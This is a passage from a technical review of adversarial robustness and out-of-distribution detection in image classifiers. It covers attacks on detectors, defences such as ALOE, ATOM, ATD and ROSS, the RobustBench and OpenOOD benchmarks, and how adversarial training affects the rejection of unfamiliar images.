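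Adversarially training the classifier made the detectors look safer than they were. Five of the six detectors then accepted between 48% and 66% of the altered ImageNet photographs, and the sixth accepted 96.7%. One of the detectors is an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses and reconstructs an image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliarity. Its acceptance rate fell from 82.5% to 53.5% when the classifier changed, but it does not use the classifier, so it would still accept the altered images it had accepted before. The attack also had to make the classifier output a chosen label, and presumably it became less effective against the detector because the new classifier was harder to fool. Another detector, ODIN, accepted 49.2% of the altered photographs but 72.8% of unaltered photographs of the same kind, so an attacker who only wanted images to be accepted would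 have done better to leave them unaltered.

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) asked whether larger networks solve the problem. He tested them on near-OOD detection, a hard case where unknown classes look much like known ones, with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unknown one. A Vision Transformer, a large image network pretrained on millions of other photographs, reached an AUROC of 98.0% with Mahalanobis distance, slightly above a human benchmark of about 96%. When he altered the CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255, its AUROC fell to 41.3%. With softmax confidence as the score, it fell from 94.3% to 27.5%. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did worst, falling from 94.7% to below 10%.

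Two simple changes reduced the effect of the attack. The first was to use relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a term for how far an image lies from the training data as a whole. With this score, the attack lowered the AUROC only from 97.1% to 71.8%. The second was to average that score over two networks that took smaller input images, which raised the AUROC under attack to 78.6%.

But these large drops came from attacks on the enlarged image that the Vision Transformer takes as input, which has 384 by 384 pixels, 144 times as many as the CIFAR original. When Fort confined the attack to the original 32 by 32 pixels, the AUROC with ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell only to 93.1%. So the networks are much more vulnerable to an attacker who can submit a full-resolution image than to one who can alter only the small original.

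Fort did not train his networks for unified robustness, but two other experiments come close to it. In one test, Song and colleagues combined adversarial training with outlier exposure, and the detector still accepted 65.6% of the altered ImageNet photographs. Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with a variant trained on altered ID images and unaltered outliers, which match the two parts of the goal. On CIFAR-10, the variant's FPR95 rose from 10.5% without an attack to 88.9% when they altered the ID and OOD test images by up to 1/255. Part of this rise comes from the altered ID images, which score lower, so the threshold must be lowered to accept 95% of them. Even so, a network trained for the narrower goal offered very little protection when OOD images were altered too.

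### Earlier defences at a larger budget

By 2022, several groups had published defences for the rejection step, but many had tested them with small budgets or with attacks on the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the tests with PGD aimed at the detector and a budget of 8/255. When they altered both ID and OOD images, the best AUROC of any earlier defence was 0.415 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 0.363 with CIFAR-100. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates altered OOD images as more familiar than altered ID images.

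The table gives their AUROC results for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy, and its row reports results for the HAT-trained network with an ordinary softmax threshold.

| Method | No attack | ID images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
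| HAT, softmax | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The last column is the harshest test because the attacker alters every image, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that altering both in-distribution and OOD images effectively doubles the attack budget. Someone trying to get an OOD image accepted needs to alter only that image, and several defences stayed slightly above chance under that attack. The HAT network was trained without outliers, yet it did as well as ALOE on altered OOD images. With OpenMax in place of softmax, it reached 0.648. Adversarial training on known classes evidently gives the rejection step some protection, though not enough to rely on.

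### ALOE, ATOM and ATD

The three named defences differ in which altered images they use for training. ALOE alters both ID images and outliers. In Chen and colleagues' tests at 1/255, FPR95 on altered CIFAR-10 data was 54.0% with ALOE, compared with 88.9% for the variant with unaltered outliers and 99.99% for ordinary outlier exposure. Adding ODIN lowered it to 41.6%. The rate was still 92.0% on CIFAR-100, but only 0.7% on a German traffic-sign dataset. Road signs look quite unlike the scenes and textures in the OOD test sets, so they are easier to tell apart. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the budget grew to 8/255, as the table shows.

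ATOM alters outliers and leaves ID images unchanged. As Karunanayake and colleagues describe it, the network has one extra class for "unknown" and rejects images based on that class's score. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM draws a large sample of outliers, ranks them by how familiar they look to the current network, and keeps a batch from near the familiar end, because the network would learn little from easy outliers. It then alters half of the batch with PGD and trains the network to put the whole batch in the extra class.

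The survey lists an AUROC of 88.9% for ATOM on altered OOD images at 8/255, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 44.7%. The two tests used partly different images, and the later attack took 100 steps. The gap is large enough that neither number should be relied on alone. ATOM's weakness to altered ID images is less surprising, because its training never included any. An attacker can easily make it reject ID images, and such an attack lowered its AUROC from 98.3% to 15.6%.

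ATD, the method that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, is designed to provide better outliers than any fixed collection. It uses a HAT network without its last layer to turn images into features. A small second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the features of ID images from those of outliers. Some of the outliers are photographs of food. The others are features produced by a generator, which is trained to make the discriminator classify them as ID. ATD alters the ID images and the food photographs during training. It leaves the generated features unaltered because the generator is already trained to get them misclassified, and altering them made the results worse.

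When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier, ATD still labelled 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ATD therefore performs the tasks of unified robustness and partly performs the excluded task of rejecting altered OOD inputs, which counts against any claim that these inputs are too hard to include. But ATD uses a second network, a discriminator, to reject inputs, and the accuracy figure does not measure how many of the correctly labelled images the discriminator would have accepted. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, ATD's AUROC was only 0.553 when both ID and OOD inputs were altered, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

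A few groups have tried to prove robustness instead of testing it against attacks. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues that computes an upper limit on the network's confidence under any allowed change to an OOD image. At a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255, the guaranteed AUROC was 67.8%, and the AUROC under the attacks tried was 68.6%, so a stronger attack could lower the AUROC by at most 0.8 points. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the budget, so an attacker can avoid it by submitting a different picture.

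### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has favoured post-hoc detectors, which need no retraining. PRO, a detector published in 2025, alters each incoming image in the direction that lowers its score, because this tends to reduce the classifier's confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that this protects mainly against attacks on ID images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one version of PRO had an AUROC of 56.0% when attackers lowered the scores of ID images but 10.5% when they raised the scores of OOD images.

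Their own framework, ROSS, makes 25 copies of each image with random noise and computes an existing OOD score for every copy. It takes the median, $S_{\text{med}}$, and a measure of how widely the scores scatter, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, on the assumption that scores scatter less for familiar images. The final score is

$$S=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

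where $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.5 and two images both have a median of 0.9. If the first image's scores scatter by 0.02, it gets 1.9, and if the second's scatter by 0.10, it gets 1.1. An image with a median below 0.5 gets no bonus however steady its scores are, so the formula does not reward images that the network steadily finds unfamiliar.

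ROSS's main advance is that it performs about equally well whether the attack alters in-distribution or OOD images, but its absolute results remain poor. Its best version at 8/255 has an AUROC of about 59% on CIFAR-10 and below 45% on CIFAR-100. It accepts 82% and 86% of the altered OOD images respectively, compared with more than 99% for the underlying detector without ROSS. The attack in this comparison followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attacker who accounts for the noise and the median may do better, which Stoica and colleagues discuss in an appendix. They also concede that adversarially trained defences may be preferable against stronger attacks.

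ROSS and ATD are hard to compare because their test images, scores and attacks all differ. Karunanayake and colleagues had already complained that robust OOD detection lacks a common benchmark. Some of the studies they summarize limit the change to each pixel value, with limits from 0.001 to 8/255, while others limit the overall size of the change. Stoica and colleagues' main results under attack still cover only the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rejecting unknown images altered within the usual budget thus remains largely unsolved, which is a practical reason to pursue the narrower goal first.

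### Where the narrower goal fits

Unified robustness suits systems that receive out-of-distribution inputs by accident, while attackers have reason to alter in-distribution ones. For example, a technician may send a hospital's X-ray classifier a scan of the wrong body part by mistake. If someone alters scans to change a diagnosis, perhaps for an insurance claim, the scans still show the expected body part. The same applies to a camera that sorts parts on a production line, where stray objects get onto the belt but nobody has designed them to pass as parts.

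Driving fits this goal less well than the survey's example suggests. The goal covers a vandalised road sign and an unknown object in the road, but not the altered mailbox in the example by Chen and colleagues. Someone with paint and access to the roadside could alter either the sign or the mailbox.

The goal leaves systems exposed when their users choose what to submit and benefit from having it accepted. Karunanayake and colleagues motivate their survey with fraud and malware detection, counting altered transactions and files as adversarial inputs and new kinds of fraud and malware as OOD inputs. But people who create a new kind of malware usually also want it to look harmless, so the most important input for a malware detector is both unfamiliar and altered. A filter for uploaded pictures has a similar problem. For these systems, a low FPR95 on clean OOD inputs indicates protection against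 accidents, and they need a separate test in which the attacker targets the rejection step with whatever input works best.

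## How can one test whether a single model meets both demands?

A fair test of the repaired condition needs one trained network, one stated threshold, a strong attack on the ID test images, and clean OOD images unlike any outliers used in training. Four shares then describe the result:

- clean ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly
- attacked ID images that it accepts and labels correctly
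- attacked ID images that it accepts and mislabels
- clean OOD images that it accepts

Most published papers report less than this. Karunanayake and colleagues describe the usual practice as reporting two separate measures, such as an error rate on adversarial inputs and an AUROC on out-of-distribution inputs.

### What two headline numbers leave open

Suppose a classifier labels 55 of 100 attacked ID images correctly, and its detector rejects 25 of the same images. The user receives all 55 correct labels if every rejected image was mislabelled, but only 30 if every rejected image was labelled correctly.

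Let $a$ be the robust accuracy, $b$ the share of attacked images accepted, and $j$ the share both accepted and correct. Then

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ j\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

The upper bound holds because every image counted in $j$ is also counted in $a$ and in $b$. For the lower bound, every image that fails is mislabelled, rejected or both, so the share that fails is at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$. Therefore $j$ is at least $a+b-1$, which is 30% here.

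The share accepted with a wrong label is $b-j$, which lies between 20% and 45%. Two systems with the same headline numbers could therefore differ more than twofold in how often an attacked image produces a wrong label.

Multiplying 55% by 75% gives 41%, but this equals $j$ only if rejection is independent of correctness. With softmax confidence as the score, the classifier tends to reject mislabelled images near a class boundary, which raises $j$ towards 55%. An attacker who pushes wrong labels to high confidence lowers $j$, because the classifier then mostly rejects correctly labelled images whose confidence the attack has weakened.

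The formula also works when $a$ and $b$ come from different attacks, one on the label and one on the rejection step. An image passes the strict test only if no allowed change makes the classifier mislabel it or the detector reject it. But real attacks miss some failures, so measured values of $a$ and $b$ may be too high. The upper bound on $j$ still holds, but the lower bound may be too high. An evaluator who records the label and the score for every attacked image can measure $j$ directly for the attacks tried.

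### Setting the threshold

The evaluator should set the threshold on clean ID images not used in the test, and keep it fixed for attacked ID images and clean OOD images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues hold out 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for choosing settings and test on the other 9,000. They also hold out a separate set of OOD images for tuning, because earlier researchers had tuned detectors on the test images and got overoptimistic results. With a sample of 1,000, a threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out images will typically accept between 93.6% and 96.4% of new ones.

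Lowering the threshold lets the system accept more attacked ID images, but also more clean OOD images. The table below continues the example, with a robust accuracy of 55%. It assumes that the scores of clean ID, attacked ID and clean OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, and that the original threshold accepts 20% of clean OOD images.

| Threshold set to accept | Attacked ID accepted | Accepted and correct | Accepted and mislabelled | Clean OOD accepted |
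|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of clean ID | 75% | 30–55% | 20–45% | 20% |
| 85% of attacked ID | 85% | 40–55% | 30–45% | 32% |
| 95% of attacked ID | 95% | 50–55% | 40–45% | 55% |

Lowering the threshold to accept 20 more of every 100 attacked images also accepts 35 more of every 100 OOD images. It can't raise the share of correct labels above 55%, because the detector doesn't change the classifier's labels. If the original 25 rejections were all mislabelled images, the lower threshold only accepts more mislabelled images and more OOD images.

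A paper that uses the first threshold for OOD images and the last for attacked images could report that the system accepts 20% of OOD images and 95% of attacked images, even though no single threshold achieves both.

### Why both figures must come from one network

Changing how a network is trained can make it more accurate on known classes but worse at OOD detection. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that the later versions of the models in torchvision, a widely used library of trained image networks, classify more accurately than the earlier versions but are significantly worse at OOD detection.

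*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the effect of the training method by keeping the architecture and training data the same. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with different methods, including adversarial training. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on each version, using eight OOD datasets.

Average AUROC across the detectors tended to rise with clean accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, and then to fall slightly. Both correlations were weak (0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it), and the size of the fall ranged from negligible to pronounced depending on the detector. So even when the architecture and dataset are fixed, robust accuracy from one training run and AUROC from another do not together describe any network that someone could deploy.

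### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The evaluator must choose PGD's settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack largely removes these choices. Its standard version runs four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and one that changes random squares of the image and needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

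Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They report that AutoAttack had given more accurate robustness estimates than the original publications for almost all the defences in an earlier large study. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network has 0%. Four published defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% have robust accuracies below 1.5%.

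AutoAttack can itself miss failures, so Croce and colleagues invite other researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. The leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any of these attacks beside the AutoAttack figure:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | PGD with an approximate gradient |
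| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images crafted against the network it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Repeated restarts, including of the gradient-free attack |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's features, so the gradient gives an attacker little guidance. The stronger attack uses a smoother function to compute the gradient, but still tests the altered image on the real network. If this attack were left out of the evaluation, MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard instead of second.

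On ImageNet, RobustBench uses a smaller budget of 4/255, and in 2024 its leading entries scored just below 60%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large Vision Transformer trained on a web-scale image dataset. If the previous record was the RobustBench figure, the new one is about 71%.

These percentages measure only label accuracy, not rejection. Since $j$ cannot exceed $a$, the leading CIFAR-10 network could accept and correctly label at most 73.71% of the attacked images with any added detector.

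### Attacking the whole system

In a joint test, the attacker should know the network, the OOD score and the threshold. The attack alters an ID image within the budget, while the OOD test images remain unaltered, as unified robustness requires. The evaluator then needs to search separately for any failure and for a wrong label that the system accepts.

An attack succeeds if it causes either a rejection or a wrong label. The evaluator can run one attack on the label and another on the score, and count the image as failed if either succeeds. With softmax confidence and a threshold τ of at least 0.5, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss is enough, because it lowers the true class's probability. The evaluator then counts a success when that probability is at or below τ, instead of waiting for the label to change.

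To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must alter an image so that it both fools the classifier and passes the detector. If the detection score is softmax confidence, an attack does both by continuing to raise the wrong class's probability after the predicted label changes.

Other scores need an attack that combines them explicitly. One suitable objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \min\Big(\max_{k\neq y} z_k(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta),\ \ c\,\big[s(x+\delta)-\tau\big]\Big)$$

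where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $y$ is the true class, and $c$ is a positive constant that puts the two parts on a similar scale. The result is positive only if a wrong class has the largest logit and the score is above the threshold. Suppose a wrong class already leads by 2, the score is 0.1 below τ, and $c$ is 10. The two parts are 2 and −1, so the minimum is −1 and the next step works on raising the score.

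The objective uses the score $s$ because the decision to accept or reject jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it gives PGD no useful gradient. Karunanayake and colleagues expect that more sophisticated detectors, such as ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, may be harder to evade. But a detector can also seem harder to evade than it is because its gradients mislead the attack, as happened with MeanSparse, so the evaluator should try approximate gradients on such detectors too.

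Running AutoAttack and passing its images to the detector cannot replace these tests. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch AutoAttack images at 8/255 almost perfectly. Other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. If rejections counted as successes, a system tested only with AutoAttack would therefore look far safer than it is. Under the strict rule, the same system would do badly because it would reject nearly every attacked image, including those the classifier still labeled correctly.

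### Near and far OOD images

How hard it is to reject OOD images depends on which images the evaluator chooses. *OpenOOD* (2022), which describes the benchmark's first version, distinguishes two kinds. Near-OOD images differ from the ID images only in class, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in appearance or source.

In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, as near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Their far-OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene dataset because these overlapped with CIFAR classes. If those images had stayed in, a detector that correctly accepted a photograph of a known class would have been marked wrong.

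ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily separate near-OOD from far-OOD datasets by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how hard they were to detect. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, however, it did slightly worse on far-OOD images (77.8%) than on near-OOD images (80.3%). Reporting the two groups separately is therefore more informative than averaging them, and testing only on images of house numbers can give a very misleading estimate of a detector's performance.

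The best near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 in their 2023 comparison was 94.8%, from a network trained with outlier exposure. On ImageNet, the best single detector was ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's activations. It reached 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD images, and training the network with AugMix augmentation raised these to 82.2% and 96.1%. But a detector's rank on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another, since ASH reached only 75.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for plain softmax confidence.

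Outlier exposure needs an extra safeguard, because a network may learn to recognise the specific outlier images it was trained on. In OpenOOD's first version, the training outliers shared classes with the test images, which Zhang and colleagues say turned the task into trivial supervised classification. For version 1.5, they started from the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, and used the remaining 597 as outliers.

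Giving the training outliers and the OOD test images separate classes may not make the test strict enough if both come from the same source. These outliers come from ImageNet, as do the Tiny ImageNet photographs in the near-OOD test. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by 8.0 points over softmax confidence, but far-OOD AUROC by only 3.7. The shared source could explain part of this difference, but the comparison cannot prove it because the near-OOD group also contains CIFAR-10, which does not come from ImageNet. A stricter test would include at least one OOD dataset that differs from the training outliers in both class and source.

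OpenOOD's FPR@95 is not the same measure as the FPR95 used so far. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. The FPR95 used so far counts accepted OOD images. The two numbers can differ for the same detector, so comparing results across papers requires checking which measure each paper used.

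OpenOOD's leaderboard site, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Two are full-spectrum benchmarks, but none includes an attacker. RobustBench includes an attacker but no rejection step. The study by Krumpl and colleagues comes closer to a joint test because it includes adversarially trained networks, but its main comparison is between AUROC and clean accuracy. To test unified robustness, an evaluator would have to run OpenOOD and RobustBench on the same network and add the joint count.

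### Why the survey's results cannot be ranked

The summary of sixteen methods by Karunanayake and colleagues is a useful guide to the literature, but the entries come from tests too different to rank. Eight of them show the range:

| Method | OOD images | Attack and budget | OOD result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | four datasets | PGD, 2/255 | AUROC 97.0% | error 82.1% |
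| Hard-sample removal | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 8/255 | detection rate 80.0% | robust accuracy 49.7% |
| Rotation prediction | five datasets | PGD, 8/255 | AUROC 96.2% | robust accuracy 50.4% |
| Adversarial pre-training | textures, scenes | PGD, 8/255 | AUROC 94.5% | robust accuracy 57.4% |
| Hybrid energy-based model | house numbers | PGD, 8/255 | AUROC 87.0% | robust accuracy 52.4% |
| Prior networks | three datasets | momentum attack, 30/128 | AUROC 96.5% | attack success 25.0% |
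| RED | house numbers | one-step attack, no budget given | AUPR 86.3% | AUPR about 75% |
| HyperGAN | typeface letters | one-step attack and PGD, no budget given | no number | no number |

AUPR, used for RED, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how many ID and OOD images the test contains, so AUPR scores from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same detector.

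The budget of 30/128 for prior networks is ambiguous because its size depends on the range of pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 60 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, more than seven times the usual budget of 8. If they run from −1 to 1, it allows a change of about 30, nearly four times the usual budget.

The survey defines attack success as the share of adversarial inputs that the detector mistakes for harmless ones, so a rejected image counts as a failed attack. This measure suits systems that refuse attacked inputs, and it does not show how many of those inputs the classifier labelled correctly. It would therefore also be wrong to convert the 25% attack success into a robust accuracy of 75%, which would put an older method above the current RobustBench leader at a much larger perturbation budget.

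The 80% detection rate for hard-sample removal measures data cleaning. According to the survey, the researchers mixed OOD images into the training data, and the method removed 80% of them. The rate does not measure how often the trained classifier would reject a new OOD image.

The pre-training result can be checked against a stronger attack. The survey reports a robust accuracy of 57.4% under PGD, while RobustBench lists the network from the same paper at 54.92% under AutoAttack. The difference is only about 2.5 points, but the four methods tested with PGD at 8/255 are also only a few points apart, so a stronger attack could change their order.

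Those four are the easiest to compare on robust accuracy, but their OOD results are not comparable because three used different OOD datasets and the fourth measured the removal of training images. The table also doesn't show whether the two results in each row came from the same trained network, or how many attacked images that network would have accepted at the threshold used for OOD images.

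## What does adversarial training do to the rejection of clean unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest candidate for unified robustness is an adversarially trained classifier with an OOD score added afterwards. Whether this works depends on how adversarial training affects the score on clean images. In most experiments, adversarial training makes the score worse, slightly at small training budgets and substantially at the budgets researchers normally use.

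### A large loss on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues measured this effect in their 2020 study of attacks on OOD images. They compared ordinary versions of a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, with versions adversarially trained using PGD with a budget of 8/255, all on CIFAR-10. They tested each detector on 1,000 unaltered images from each of six OOD sources.

Four of the detectors depend on the classifier: ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, outlier exposure, and Network Agnostophobia, which is closely related to outlier exposure. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, changes each image slightly to raise its highest softmax probability, and uses that probability as the score. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training. VOC12 is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes and objects.

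| Detector | ImageNet | VOC12 | Internet photographs | MNIST digits | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 → 72.8 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 28.2 → 77.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 → 58.6 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 15.6 → 55.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 → 46.0 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 8.9 → 9.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 → 68.6 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 18.5 → 71.9 | 0 → 93.7 |

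A second kind of noise gave much the same results as the first. Over all 24 combinations of detector and OOD source, the rate rose in 19, stayed at zero in four, and fell in one. The fall, from 76.5% to 73.1%, is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. The noise results are the strangest, because random pixels look nothing like a cat or a truck, yet ODIN accepted practically all of them with adversarial training.

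Two other detectors, an autoencoder and Deep-SVDD, do not use the classifier, so adversarial training leaves them unchanged. On VOC12, the autoencoder accepted 56.1% of the photographs and Deep-SVDD accepted 51.6%. Every classifier-based detector did better than both after ordinary training but worse than both after adversarial training. This is a drawback of using a single shared network, since adversarial training does not harm a separate detector. But neither separate detector was a good alternative, because both accepted over 90% of the internet photographs, which all four classifier-based detectors handled better even after adversarial training.

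Song and colleagues also tried Tiny ImageNet as the known dataset, where the detectors were already so poor that they could not get much worse. ODIN accepted 86.4% of VOC12 photographs before adversarial training and 88.9% after it. But it accepted no MNIST digits before the training and all of them after it.

The experiment used only one training budget, so it can't show whether a smaller one would have done less harm. Song and colleagues also did not report the two classifiers' accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training normally lowers.

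### The size of the training budget

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested nine detectors on each of eight ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers that had been adversarially trained with varying budgets. Each budget limited the ℓ2 norm of the adversarial change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. An ImageNet network typically takes about 150,000 pixel values as input. If these values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could shift all of them by about 0.7 on the 0-to-255 scale, or make larger changes to fewer pixels.

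Adversarial training had little effect on detection at small perturbation budgets but made it markedly worse at large ones. With softmax confidence as the score, the network trained at a budget of 1 had an error rate 15.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary network.

That error rate, called DER99, differs from FPR95. Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should reject every image the classifier would get wrong, whether or not it shows a known class. They set the threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the classifier labels correctly. DER99 then counts an error whenever the detector rejects an image the classifier labels correctly or accepts one it labels incorrectly. Four of their eight test sets show known classes, some of them corrupted or redrawn, so a less accurate classifier can have a higher DER99 even if it treats unknown classes the same way.

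ResNet-50 loses about 5.4 points of clean accuracy at a budget of 1, according to later measurements by Krumpl and colleagues. If the loss were the same on all four known-class sets, the newly mislabelled images would account for at most 2.7 of the 15.3 points, because the average covers eight sets. The rest could come from accepting more unknown classes, or from accepting more of the known-class images that the ordinary network had also mislabelled but had rejected. The average does not separate these two sources.

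Krumpl and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only how well detectors separate ID from OOD images. Their 56 versions of ResNet-50 include 15 from an adversarial training procedure, one of which is a control with a perturbation budget of zero. Each AUROC and FPR95 below is an average over 21 detectors and eight datasets of unaltered OOD images.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
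|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (control) | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.6% | 88.9% | 43.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% | 48.1% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Per pixel, 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| Per pixel, 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Per pixel, 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

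At the smallest budgets, any harm adversarial training does to OOD detection is too small to see. The networks trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 have AUROCs of 88.5%, 88.4% and 88.9%. These don't follow the order of the budgets, so differences of half a point probably reflect chance in training. The harm is obvious by 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, where the average detector accepts about 65 of every 100 OOD images, against 42 for the control.

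Training at 0.5/255 would avoid most of this loss of rejection, but would give a builder no reason to expect protection against an attack eight times that size. Krumpl and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, so their results show how rejection of clean unfamiliar inputs varies with the perturbation size used in training, but not how much rejection a network loses for each point of robust accuracy it gains.

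### Is the lower accuracy to blame?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and OOD detection together, so the first loss might cause the second. One route is simple. Detectors tend to give low scores to ID images that the classifier mislabels, and a less accurate classifier has more of these. AUROC is an average over ID images, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}=q\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

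Here $q$ is clean accuracy, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC when the only ID images in the test are those the classifier labels correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC when the only ID images are those it mislabels.

Krumpl and colleagues measured $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ across their networks. For softmax confidence, they were 90.7% and 67.7%, a gap of 23 points. If those values stayed fixed while accuracy fell from 75.9% to 54.6%, as it does at 8/255, the AUROC would fall by about 4.9 points. The average gap over all detectors was only about 10 points, which would give a fall of 2.1 points. The average AUROC actually fell by 18.3 points. The gap may be wider in adversarially trained networks, but it would have to be enormous to account for the whole loss, so correctly labelled images must also have become harder to tell from OOD ones. This fits their finding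 that $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ rise and fall together from one network to the next.

A weaker network might simply have learned worse features, in which case any other training method with the same accuracy should reject OOD images equally badly. At around 70% accuracy, this is roughly true when measured by AUROC. The network trained at 2/255 has an accuracy of 69.1% and an AUROC of 83.4%, while one trained briefly with MoCo v3, which first learns features without labels, has 69.0% and 84.1%. A longer MoCo v3 run reaches 72.8% and 85.3%, and the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 has a higher AUROC than this longer run at nearly the same accuracy. The gap is larger on FPR95, where the network trained at 2/255 accepts 59.0% of OOD images and the shorter MoCo v3 run accepts 50.3%.

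At larger budgets, adversarially trained networks reject OOD images less well than a standard network of similar accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples, only on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks, has an accuracy of 60.2%, below the 63.9% of the network adversarially trained at 4/255. Yet its AUROC is higher, at 84.7% compared with 80.3%, and it accepts fewer OOD images, 47.2% compared with 65.5%. Lower accuracy therefore does not fully explain the worse rejection at the usual budget. This conclusion rests on one network, since every other network in the study without adversarial training has an accuracy of at least 67%.

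High accuracy doesn't ensure good OOD detection either, and training for it could reduce detection as much as training for robustness does. TorchVision 2, a modern training recipe designed for accuracy, gives ResNet-50 an accuracy of 80.9% but an AUROC of only 74.3%. The network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 has almost exactly the same AUROC, with an accuracy of 56.2%.

### Some detectors lose much more than others

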